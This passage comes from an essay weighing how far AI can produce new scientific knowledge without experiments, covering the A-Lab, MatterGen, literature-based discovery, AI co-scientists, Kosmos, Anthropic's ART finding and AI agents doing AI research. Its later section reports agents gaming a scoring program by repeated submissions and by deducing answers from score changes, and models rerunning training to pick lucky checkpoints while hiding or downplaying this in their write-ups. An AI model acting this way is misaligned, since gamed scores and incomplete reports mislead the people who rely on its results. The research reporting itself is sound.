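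1. For each target, the software collected known crystals that contained the same elements. Nobody had given it a measured pattern for the target, so it calculated one from the target's DFT structure.
2. It simulated 200 patterns for each crystal, with imperfections such as strain and impurities, and trained a neural network to recognise them.
3. A hundred variants of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random, voted on which crystals were in the powder.
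4. Another program adjusted the amounts and dimensions of these crystals until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one as closely as possible. This is called Rietveld refinement.
5. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the attempt was a success. Otherwise the A-Lab tried another recipe, if it had one left.

When the automated fit was poor, people analysed the pattern by hand. If they suspected that atoms were sharing positions at random, they tried a disordered version of the target and still counted a match as a success.

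The X-ray measurements were real observations and could have shown that a target was absent. But the software also had to rule out every mixture of known compounds that would produce a similar pattern, which is much harder.

### The reanalysis and the correction

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the published diffraction patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The A-Lab paper classed 36 compounds as full successes, including two made with human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues found at least one problem in 35 of them, and more than one in many.

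| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how this happened. The prediction puts magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak. The crystal's repeating cube is 4.203 ångströms wide, between the values for magnesium oxide (4.214) and nickel oxide (4.172). The width of such mixtures changes almost in proportion to their composition, so the share of nickel among the metal atoms is about

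(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 26%.

The recipe called for 25%, so the powder had the right ingredients in the right proportions, but its atoms were in no particular order. It was a mixture of two oxides that chemists had studied for years.

In other cases, X-rays could not have settled the question. One target contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, with the tin and antimony in separate positions. A disordered version, in which they share positions, was already known. X-rays scatter from electrons, and the tin and antimony ions in this compound have 46 each, so the two versions give almost identical patterns. No person or program could tell them apart from the pattern, just as the activity of the two genes could not show which controlled the other. Leeman and colleagues chose the known compound because it explained the data without assuming anything new.

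Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the robots' work, but it does not justify the word "novel" in the paper's title.

*Nature* published an *Author Correction* in January 2026, in which Szymanski and colleagues explain that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

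The correction does not refute Leeman and colleagues' main conclusion, since the A-Lab could have made 36 of its targets without any being new to science. The two groups still disagree about whether the A-Lab made some of its targets, because Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success. Szymanski and colleagues also note in the corrected paper that chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The 63% success rate may therefore overestimate how often the A-Lab would succeed with compounds that nobody has made.

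Newer software tests rival explanations more systematically. *Dara* (2025) describes a program that searches through combinations of crystals, fits each promising one to the pattern and reports the alternatives. In its developers' tests, it matched a human expert. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports that the A-Lab's updated analysis also sends ambiguous patterns to a person. These checks matter more as experiments get faster, because unreliable interpretation would produce mistakes faster too. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

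### A compound from 1971

Microsoft's MatterGen, presented in January 2025, generates crystals with properties that the user specifies. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni and colleagues (2025) tested it by asking for crystals with four levels of stiffness and generating 8,192 candidates for each. Automatic filters, including one for novelty, left 75. The researchers tried to make four of these and succeeded with one, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. As in the A-Lab, the powder was a disordered version of the predicted crystal.

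Juelsholt (2026) found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that chemists had first described essentially the same compound in 1971. It was in the reference data that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty. The check missed it partly because the old entry has tantalum and chromium sharing positions, while MatterGen's prediction puts them in separate positions. The two descriptions also use different axes, so the structures match only after one is rotated by 90 degrees.

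The main failure was that the material was not new. The powder was real and fairly stiff, at 169 gigapascals against a target of 200, though the compound from the 1970s is stiffer, at 181. Juelsholt also disputes what Zeni and colleagues made. They assumed in their analysis that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. When Juelsholt reanalysed the same X-ray data with realistic vibrations, tantalum's share of the metal atoms came out at 43% instead of 33%, closer to the 50% of the old compound. Juelsholt warns that the 43% may also be wrong, because Zeni and colleagues did not describe their instrument in enough detail.

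Nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆ before, and chemists disagree about whether a new mixing ratio counts as a new material. If it does, a program can predict an unlimited number of "new" materials, since the proportions can vary continuously. A better comparison with existing records would have found the match before anyone synthesized the material.

### How much synthesis simulation can replace

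Individual projects have so far confirmed very few new materials compared with the number predicted. Dairaghi describes a 2024 project in which Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute and colleagues used AI to screen oxides for $2.50 per compound identified. They tried to make six and reported one new crystal, of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. In 2025 a Singapore-led group made two more new crystals of the same general type. These are real discoveries, but they do not establish a success rate for the field, because chemists rarely publish their failures.

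Better simulation can reduce failures, but average accuracy is not enough. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's accuracy on energies from its ability to identify stable crystals. *Matbench Discovery*, an earlier account of the same benchmark, explains that most materials lie close to the boundary between stable and unstable (the convex hull), so small errors produce many false positives. Suppose that a compound is 10 meV per atom above the hull, and that a model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 30 meV. The model will classify the compound as stable about 37% of the time, or 16% of the time if the standard deviation is 10 meV.

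These benchmarks measure how well fast models reproduce DFT, so a model with a perfect score would still have DFT's errors. A correct energy also doesn't show how to make the material. Only 30% of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their target, and 11 of its 17 clear failures involved reactions that were too slow. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relationship between calculated stability and success among the A-Lab's targets, which were all on or near the hull. Smit and Garcia (2026) likewise argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that data are too scarce and synthesis too complex for AI to succeed without deep chemical insight.

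Simulation is more useful for deciding what not to make, since a chemist can skip a compound whose calculated energy is far above the hull. But it can also rule out compounds that can be made. Whenever the A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, which was stable according to DFT, it got LaMnO₃ instead. DFT had placed LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the hull, far enough for many searches to reject it. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that the calculation was probably wrong because chemists had been making LaMnO₃ for years. If LaMnO₃ had been unknown, DFT would have given a program no basis for selecting it.

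## New biology from existing papers and data

Biologists have no method like DFT for calculating how a body behaves from its atoms, so an AI without a laboratory has to work with what people have already measured and published. Kelly is very probably right that nobody could work out the whole human body that way. But more than twenty years before he wrote *Thinkism*, an information scientist found a new medical hypothesis just by reading, and a clinical trial later supported it.

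### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson of the University of Chicago described the method now called literature-based discovery in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). One set of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has connected A to C because the people who read one set don't read the other.

In Swanson's example, C was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small arteries of the fingers close up in the cold. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients tended to have thick blood, sticky platelets (the cells that form clots) and blood vessels that tightened too easily. A separate group of papers, mostly about diet and heart disease, reported that fish oil (A) makes blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less prone to tighten. Swanson drew on about 60 papers and found almost no citations between the two groups. He proposed that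 fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

The inference was reasonable but far from certain. Aspirin lowers fever and malaria causes fever, yet aspirin does not cure malaria, because the fever is a result of the infection. Thick blood might likewise be a side effect of whatever causes Raynaud's. Correlations don't combine reliably either. If A and B have a correlation of a, and B and C have a correlation of b, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in the range

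ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With two fairly strong correlations of 0.7, the range runs from −0.02 to 1, so A and C might have no connection at all.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients fish oil or olive oil capsules, without telling them which, and exposed their hands to cold water. In the fish oil group, the typical time before an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, five of the 11 who took fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

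This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the two oils were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of five to one or wider in favour of fish oil about 12% of the time. The trial also narrowed the hypothesis to one kind of patient, which the papers Swanson read had given him no reason to do.

Swanson's next well-known case had a less clear outcome. In 1988 he found eleven neglected connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency. Two trials of magnesium published in 1996 had conflicting results. In one, attacks became 42% less frequent with magnesium and 16% less frequent with a placebo. In the other, about 29% of patients improved in each group.

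A computer can easily find unconnected pairs. The US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers has about 30,000 headings, which makes about 450 million possible pairs, and many of these share some intermediate term. Picking out the few pairs worth a trial is hard, and a language model that understands the papers should be much better at it than a program that counts shared terms.

### An answer that was already in the laboratory

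Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several copies of the language model Gemini. Some generate hypotheses from the literature and others criticise them. Gemini then compares the hypotheses in pairs, and the results determine their Elo ratings. Because the same model proposes and judges the hypotheses, a high rating at this stage shows only that Gemini judged a hypothesis better than others.

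José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London could check the co-scientist's answer against their own unpublished experiments. They study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria, and had wondered how identical ones could turn up in very different species. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but has to take a tail from a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), and the tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. The experiments had shown that the shells can pick up tails from phages of different species. The team gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem, without the answer. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first was essentially what the team had found.

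Penadés and colleagues had spent years on the problem. But *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the system had been given a paper the team published in 2023, whose title already included the finding that these elements steal phage tails. At the time, the team thought a cf-PICI could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also use tails floating outside the cell. The co-scientist may have found the answer because it overlooked this restriction, which had held the team back. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, "but in different bits".

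That makes it a good example of Swanson's method but a poor one of an AI working from nothing. The check was sound because the experiments were finished before the system proposed its hypothesis and could have contradicted it. But people who already knew the answer chose the question and wrote the background, which may have steered the system towards that answer. The hypothesis was also new only in that it was unpublished, and the team was about to publish it.

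In a test that came closer to prediction, researchers at Stanford asked the co-scientist for drug targets that might reduce liver scarring, then tried drugs on small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Drugs aimed at two of its three proposed targets reduced the scarring. A scientist quoted by *New Scientist* objected that these drugs were already well known to act against scarring. As with the A-Lab's crystals, the experiment succeeded but did not establish that the result was new.

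### Kosmos and the weakness of synthesis

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works on data as well as papers. A user supplies a dataset and a broad aim. For up to 12 hours, agents analyse the data and search the literature in parallel, adding their results to a shared summary that the system uses to choose their next tasks. An average run reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in the final report cites the code or paper it came from, so people can check it.

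Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports.

| Type of statement | Number checked | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

"Accurate" means something different in each row. A scientist can check an analysis by repeating it and a claim about the literature by reading the paper. A synthesis combines several results into a conclusion, and often the only available check is a specialist's opinion. A new theory would be a statement of this kind. The synthesis figure comes from 19 statements, 11 of them correct, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. If it is near 58%, an argument that needs five independent steps of this kind would have all five correct only about 6% of the time.

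Even the analyses can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Anthropic lists several mistakes agents can make with stored genetic sequences, such as treating a partial genome as complete or missing relevant records because laboratories labelled them inconsistently. Rerunning the same code would reproduce the mistake.

Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven findings from Kosmos. Three of them reproduced results from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not accessed during its runs, and the other four were new. The three reproductions are better evidence that the method works, because other researchers had reached the same results independently. The new findings matter more if they are true, but there were no existing results to compare them with.

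### What 950 agents found in viral DNA

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) describes a much larger search. The full technical report is *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. They started from the observation that genetic databases double in size every four years, while the programs biologists use to search them look only for features specified in advance. Experts can notice other unusual features by eye, but they can't read billions of sequences.

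About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours on a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins, looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

One report described a system that Anthropic calls ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in unusually large phages and has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it, and a row of evenly spaced repeats about 200 letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, whose repeats help store the guides that direct an enzyme to its target.

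Stored sequences are enough to verify that the repeats exist. Two random stretches of DNA match for 30 letters in a row about once in 10¹⁸ comparisons, so a long row of similar units is not a coincidence. Learning what the repeats do requires experiments, so Anthropic's scientists turned to their own laboratory. In phages that infect *Staphylococcus* bacteria, they found that the repeats are copied into separate short RNA molecules during infection.

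| Claim about ART | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA contains the repeats | Stored sequences | Confirmed |
| The repeats produce separate short RNAs | Laboratory work | Observed |
| The enzyme copies RNA into DNA | None yet | Not shown |
| ART does something useful for the phage | None yet | Role unknown |
| ART can edit genes | None yet | Not shown |

Laboratory work therefore confirmed that the repeats are active, but not that they belong to a working enzyme system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that, according to the technical report, the researchers "have not shown that the RT [the enzyme] is active".

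Like ART, a system that Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT found earlier came from mining databases, occurs mostly in phages, and has genes beside regular repeats. But according to the McGovern Institute, where Zhang works, his team also established that the repeats encode an RNA guide and found what the guide interacts with. Comparable work is still missing for ART, and some biologists consider that work the real discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. That seems right about the biology, though it understates the value of a search that reduced 200,000 enzymes to 20 in less than a day. Zhang called the ART finding "genuinely intriguing".

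People also dispute who found ART first. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so Anthropic claims to have discovered only the repeats and the partner gene. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had published none of it, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had been sharing their research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and knew of no published description of ART. Mestre told CNN that he was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work and could not prove that it had.

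If both accounts are accurate, ART was new to the public record, but a small group of specialists already knew about it. Yoon and colleagues also have evidence about how the agent found it. In the transcripts, the agent reads the raw DNA and remarks on the repeats, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent noticed the pattern in the data, though it doesn't entirely rule out that something the model had learned earlier made it look there.

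Claude ran the search without human intervention, but people chose the enzyme family, reviewed the 20 reports and directed the later analysis. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, who presumably knew which report to follow up.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Claude's 20 reports were few enough for people to read, but many laboratories now get ideas faster than they can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These figures are self-reported, but they fit the study's conclusion that the bottleneck is moving to later stages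 of research, such as testing.

A longer list of hypotheses is still useful if somebody can tell which ones to test first. In a 2026 study, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. Few people are better placed to spot ideas that are impractical or have already been tried, although scientists may overrate ideas that build on their own work. Automated judges agreed only weakly with them, which is a problem for any system that relies on a model to rank its own hypotheses.

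Suppose an automated judge's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with experts' scores, and the judge scores 100 ideas. The top-scoring idea will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average by the judge's scoring, but only 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations above average by the experts'. About three in ten of all the ideas would score at least that well with the experts. Generating ten times as many ideas would raise the experts' score for the top idea only to about 0.65 standard deviations above average.

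Expert ratings also don't test whether an idea is true. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes a better comparison, planned by Emma Lundberg's laboratory at Stanford. Human experts and Claude would each list genes that may affect primary cilia, small antenna-like structures on cells. Claude would make its list by working through a map of the cell's molecules and how they relate to each other. The laboratory would then switch off every gene in the genome in turn to find which ones affect cilia, and count how many of those each list contains. It chose cilia because they are poorly understood, so Claude could not simply recall the answer.

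This kind of test checks Claude's list of genes against experimental results in cells instead of people's opinions. If the list is reliable, later projects could test a few hundred genes instead of the whole genome. This would save considerable money, since even a focused screen can cost more than $20,000, but each project would still need its own experiment.

Outside companies can run the experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two firms independently made and tested proteins that Claude designed to attach to particular targets. Some of the best attached several times more tightly than any previously published design. Physical testing still takes weeks, even when the software produces designs quickly.

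### When old data can test a new claim

A system can do some of this testing on stored data that it had not already used when it proposed the hypothesis. Hiding part of a dataset, as the students do in *That Alien Message*, eliminates most coincidences. Suppose a program compares the activity of 20,000 genes in sick and healthy people, and none of the genes is related to the disease. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1,000 will appear linked to it. If the program tests those 1,000 on a second group of people and requires a link in the same direction, about 25 will pass. After the same test on a third group, probably one or none will remain.

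The held-out part of a dataset has the same collection faults as the rest, such as a badly calibrated instrument or an unusual set of patients. An independent dataset from another laboratory is a better check, but it can still contain the same misleading pattern.

Hormone treatment after the menopause is the standard example of a finding from observational studies that a randomised trial contradicted. By 1991 many studies had found less heart disease in women who took oestrogen, and one pooled estimate put the reduction at 44%. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative published the results of a trial that had randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to a placebo or to oestrogen with a second hormone. Heart disease was about 29% more common in the hormone group. In the earlier studies, women who chose treatment had tended to be healthier and wealthier already, and more studies of the same kind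 would not have removed that difference.

This case also partly supports the idea that AI could produce new knowledge without experiments. *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed one of the largest of the old studies. The usual analysis had counted women who had taken hormones for years, so it missed those who had stopped or died after an early heart attack. When the researchers compared women who had just started treatment with similar women who had not, the apparent protection largely disappeared. A sufficiently careful reasoner could have done this analysis before the trial and had good reasons to prefer its result to the conflicting one from the same data, but doctors would still have wanted the trial.

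Mendelian randomization uses genetic variation as a natural experiment. Parents pass on their genetic variants more or less at random, so a variant that raises the level of some substance in the blood works like a lifelong trial of that substance. If the variant changes the level by x and the risk of a disease by y, the estimated effect of the substance on that risk is y/x.

People with more HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, tested whether HDL is the cause, as it had appeared to be for years, by studying a genetic variant that raises it. If HDL itself protected the heart, carriers should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks. In data from more than 100,000 people, the difference was about 1%, well within the range of chance. Drug trials had similar results. In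 one, also published in 2012, a drug raised patients' HDL by about a third but did not prevent heart attacks.

One of Kosmos's new findings, which uses this method, suggests that higher blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring in the heart. The conclusion depends on the genetic variant affecting the heart only through SOD2, which the data cannot fully establish. If the variant also changes another protein, that protein may explain the reduced scarring instead.

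An archive can also contain the results of real interventions. Iain Cheeseman's laboratory at MIT has knocked out thousands of genes, one per cell, across tens of millions of human cells, and photographed the results. The pictures show what losing each gene does, and Anthropic reports that researchers don't have time to investigate most of the patterns in such screens. An AI could use these pictures to verify new causal claims without new experiments. An AI agent called Biomni analyzed records of gene activity in 336,000 cells from human embryos and proposed new candidates for proteins that control other genes. It also recovered known relationships, which is some reason to trust it. But these records show only which genes were active together, so, as in the file on genes G and H, either gene in a pair might control the other.

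A new experiment is necessary when neither a researcher nor a natural event has changed the suspected cause separately from other possible causes of the effect. Judging by the published evidence, this is true of the enzyme ART. To find out what ART does for the phage, someone will have to disable it, infect bacteria with the phage and see what changes.

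## AI systems doing AI research

A researcher who wants to know what one part of an AI training method does can delete a few lines of code and run the program again, unlike a biologist studying ART. Because the training method is a program, the experiments can run in the same data centre as the AI that proposes them. This makes AI research the most important case for recursive self-improvement, because a system that did it well would need chips and electricity but no laboratory. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote only the code around a fixed language model, whereas AI research also changes how the model learns.

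### What only a training run can show

An optimizer is the part of a training program that decides how to adjust a model's weights after each batch of text. Muon, an optimizer that appeared in October 2024, treats the proposed adjustments to a layer as a matrix. Usually a few directions in this matrix are much larger than the rest. Muon makes them all roughly the same size by applying a formula several times. In a simple version of the method, the formula replaces each size s with

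1.5s − 0.5s³.

A direction of size 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00.

Algebra is enough to show that these sizes approach 1, and counting operations shows that the extra work is under 1% of the total for a small language model. A researcher can also give a plausible reason why Muon should help: it keeps larger adjustments from overwhelming small but useful ones. But none of this shows that a model will learn faster, because that depends on how the adjustments interact with the model and its text over thousands of steps. Somebody had to test Muon by training a model, and the test was the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, or by 21%.

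Results from a small training run may not hold for a large one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gains more over the older LSTM design as models grow, so a small comparison would understate its value. Computer experiments can also lead to wrong conclusions. A rule that researchers derived from training runs in 2020 implied that, with ten times as much computing power, a model should be about 5.5 times larger and trained on 1.8 times as much text. Better experiments in 2022 showed that both should grow about 3.2-fold.

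### Five thousand ideas and 21 successes

*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an AI's ideas held up in experiments. The system tried to improve on three published methods: one that identifies which agent in a team of AI agents caused a failure, one that speeds up text generation, and one that detects AI-written text. A language model proposed ideas and scored them for promise. A coding agent then implemented and ran the highest-scoring ideas, and the results went into a shared memory that guided later proposals.

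Over about a month on 16 GPUs, DeepScientist generated roughly 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21 succeeded. Its best methods raised accuracy at finding the faulty agent from 16.7% to 47.5% on one dataset, the detection score from 0.800 to 0.863, and the speed of text generation from 190 to 194 tokens per second. The last gain may be too small to matter much in practice.

The language model's scores were useful for selecting ideas. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three tasks, the success rate was effectively zero. If those ideas had succeeded as often as the selected ones, about six of the 300 would have worked. But the selection was still poor, since 98% of the selected ideas failed. People examined 300 of the failures and found that about 60% had ended early because of implementation mistakes. Those trials did not properly test the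 ideas, so the system may have discarded some good ones.

Three human reviewers gave the project's five papers an average rating of 5.00, close to the 5.08 average for submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference. They praised the ideas but rated the papers' soundness at 2.27, below the conference average of 2.59. Three experts also supervised the system and filtered out its false claims.

### A score that agents learned to game

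In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, AI agents did much better on a problem with a single clear score. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, which resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

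If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers reaches 80%, a score of 0.23 means 64.6% accuracy and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97 within five days at a cost of about $18,000. This comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers only tuned known ones. People also gave each agent a different research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents concentrated on a few and progressed more slowly.

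The agents could submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked, and they exploited this. Some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out correct answers from the score. If an agent changes one prediction and the score goes up, the new prediction is right, so n + 1 submissions would reveal the answers to n questions. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a test about judging computer code, agents bypassed the teacher by running the code. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

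Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data, allowing changes only to the settings. Both methods worked on mathematics, but only the best one also worked on coding. They then adapted another of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which is within the range of chance. They suspect that they implemented it badly, but so far there is no evidence that the method helps at that scale.

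### Rediscovering a human method

A harder task is to invent a training method that improves on a strong baseline. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and gave the problem it addresses to two AI models that had never seen the method. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

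On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods at equal training times and excluded improper gains, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better results. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Both models also presented old or ineffective techniques as new and useful. The training runs were sound evidence, but a reader who saw only the write-ups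 would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Newer models still did not match the SDPO paper's results, even though their training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly reimplementing SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several bad results.

Chance can also mislead honest researchers. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) tested seven methods by which AI agents improve their own instructions and memories, using six language models. Good changes were available, but the selection step did no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones, because of random variation in test scores. If two agents each solve about half of 200 independent problems, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of five percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes 5,000 problems. A system that improves through many small changes therefore has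 to spend most of its effort on measurement, or it will keep harmful changes as often as useful ones.

### Questions without a score

Much of AI research has no score to optimize. In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on such work (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, 2026). They gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

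The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but they quickly abandoned these on the basis of poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI services unspent. Their own automated reviews included many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of running better experiments.

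The test was small and the review was imperfect. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that their team is known for its position in the debate about recursive self-improvement, which could have influenced how they did the study. Still, the agents failed to use their remaining time and money, and that finding does not depend on anyone's taste in research.

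Automating review as well could make such tests much larger, but an automated reviewer is reliable only if it checks more than the paper's text. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. Agents that recomputed headline results from the saved files reproduced every claim they tested. In another case, an agent read the code of three papers and within 15 minutes found a serious flaw in each, including a program that had been looking up the answer key.

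Reviewers that saw only the text did much worse. They objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An objection was therefore only 1.1 times as likely for a faulty paper as for a sound one, so it was almost useless as evidence. An agent turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion and 79 did not, and nobody could have known which would do so without running the programs.

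However, running code did not help with interpreting results. Of 552 summaries that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents mistook thousands of error messages from an overloaded service for a "collapse" of self-improvement.

The agents also produced fewer new ideas than people. In the largest research area, 20% of 125 agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, test or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. But the true gap is probably smaller, because the human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which select for novelty, and the agents' studies had not been filtered this way.

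### How fast AI is improving

Companies' own records show how quickly the models are changing. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own computer code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on text it has not seen. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1, where a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options.

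In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly, but weaker evidence that AI did the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of comments on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it had not been able to exploit before. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but it would produce the same sudden drop. The measurement is also in doubt,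 because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the loss.

Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two capability indices show no break to match the recent drop in loss.

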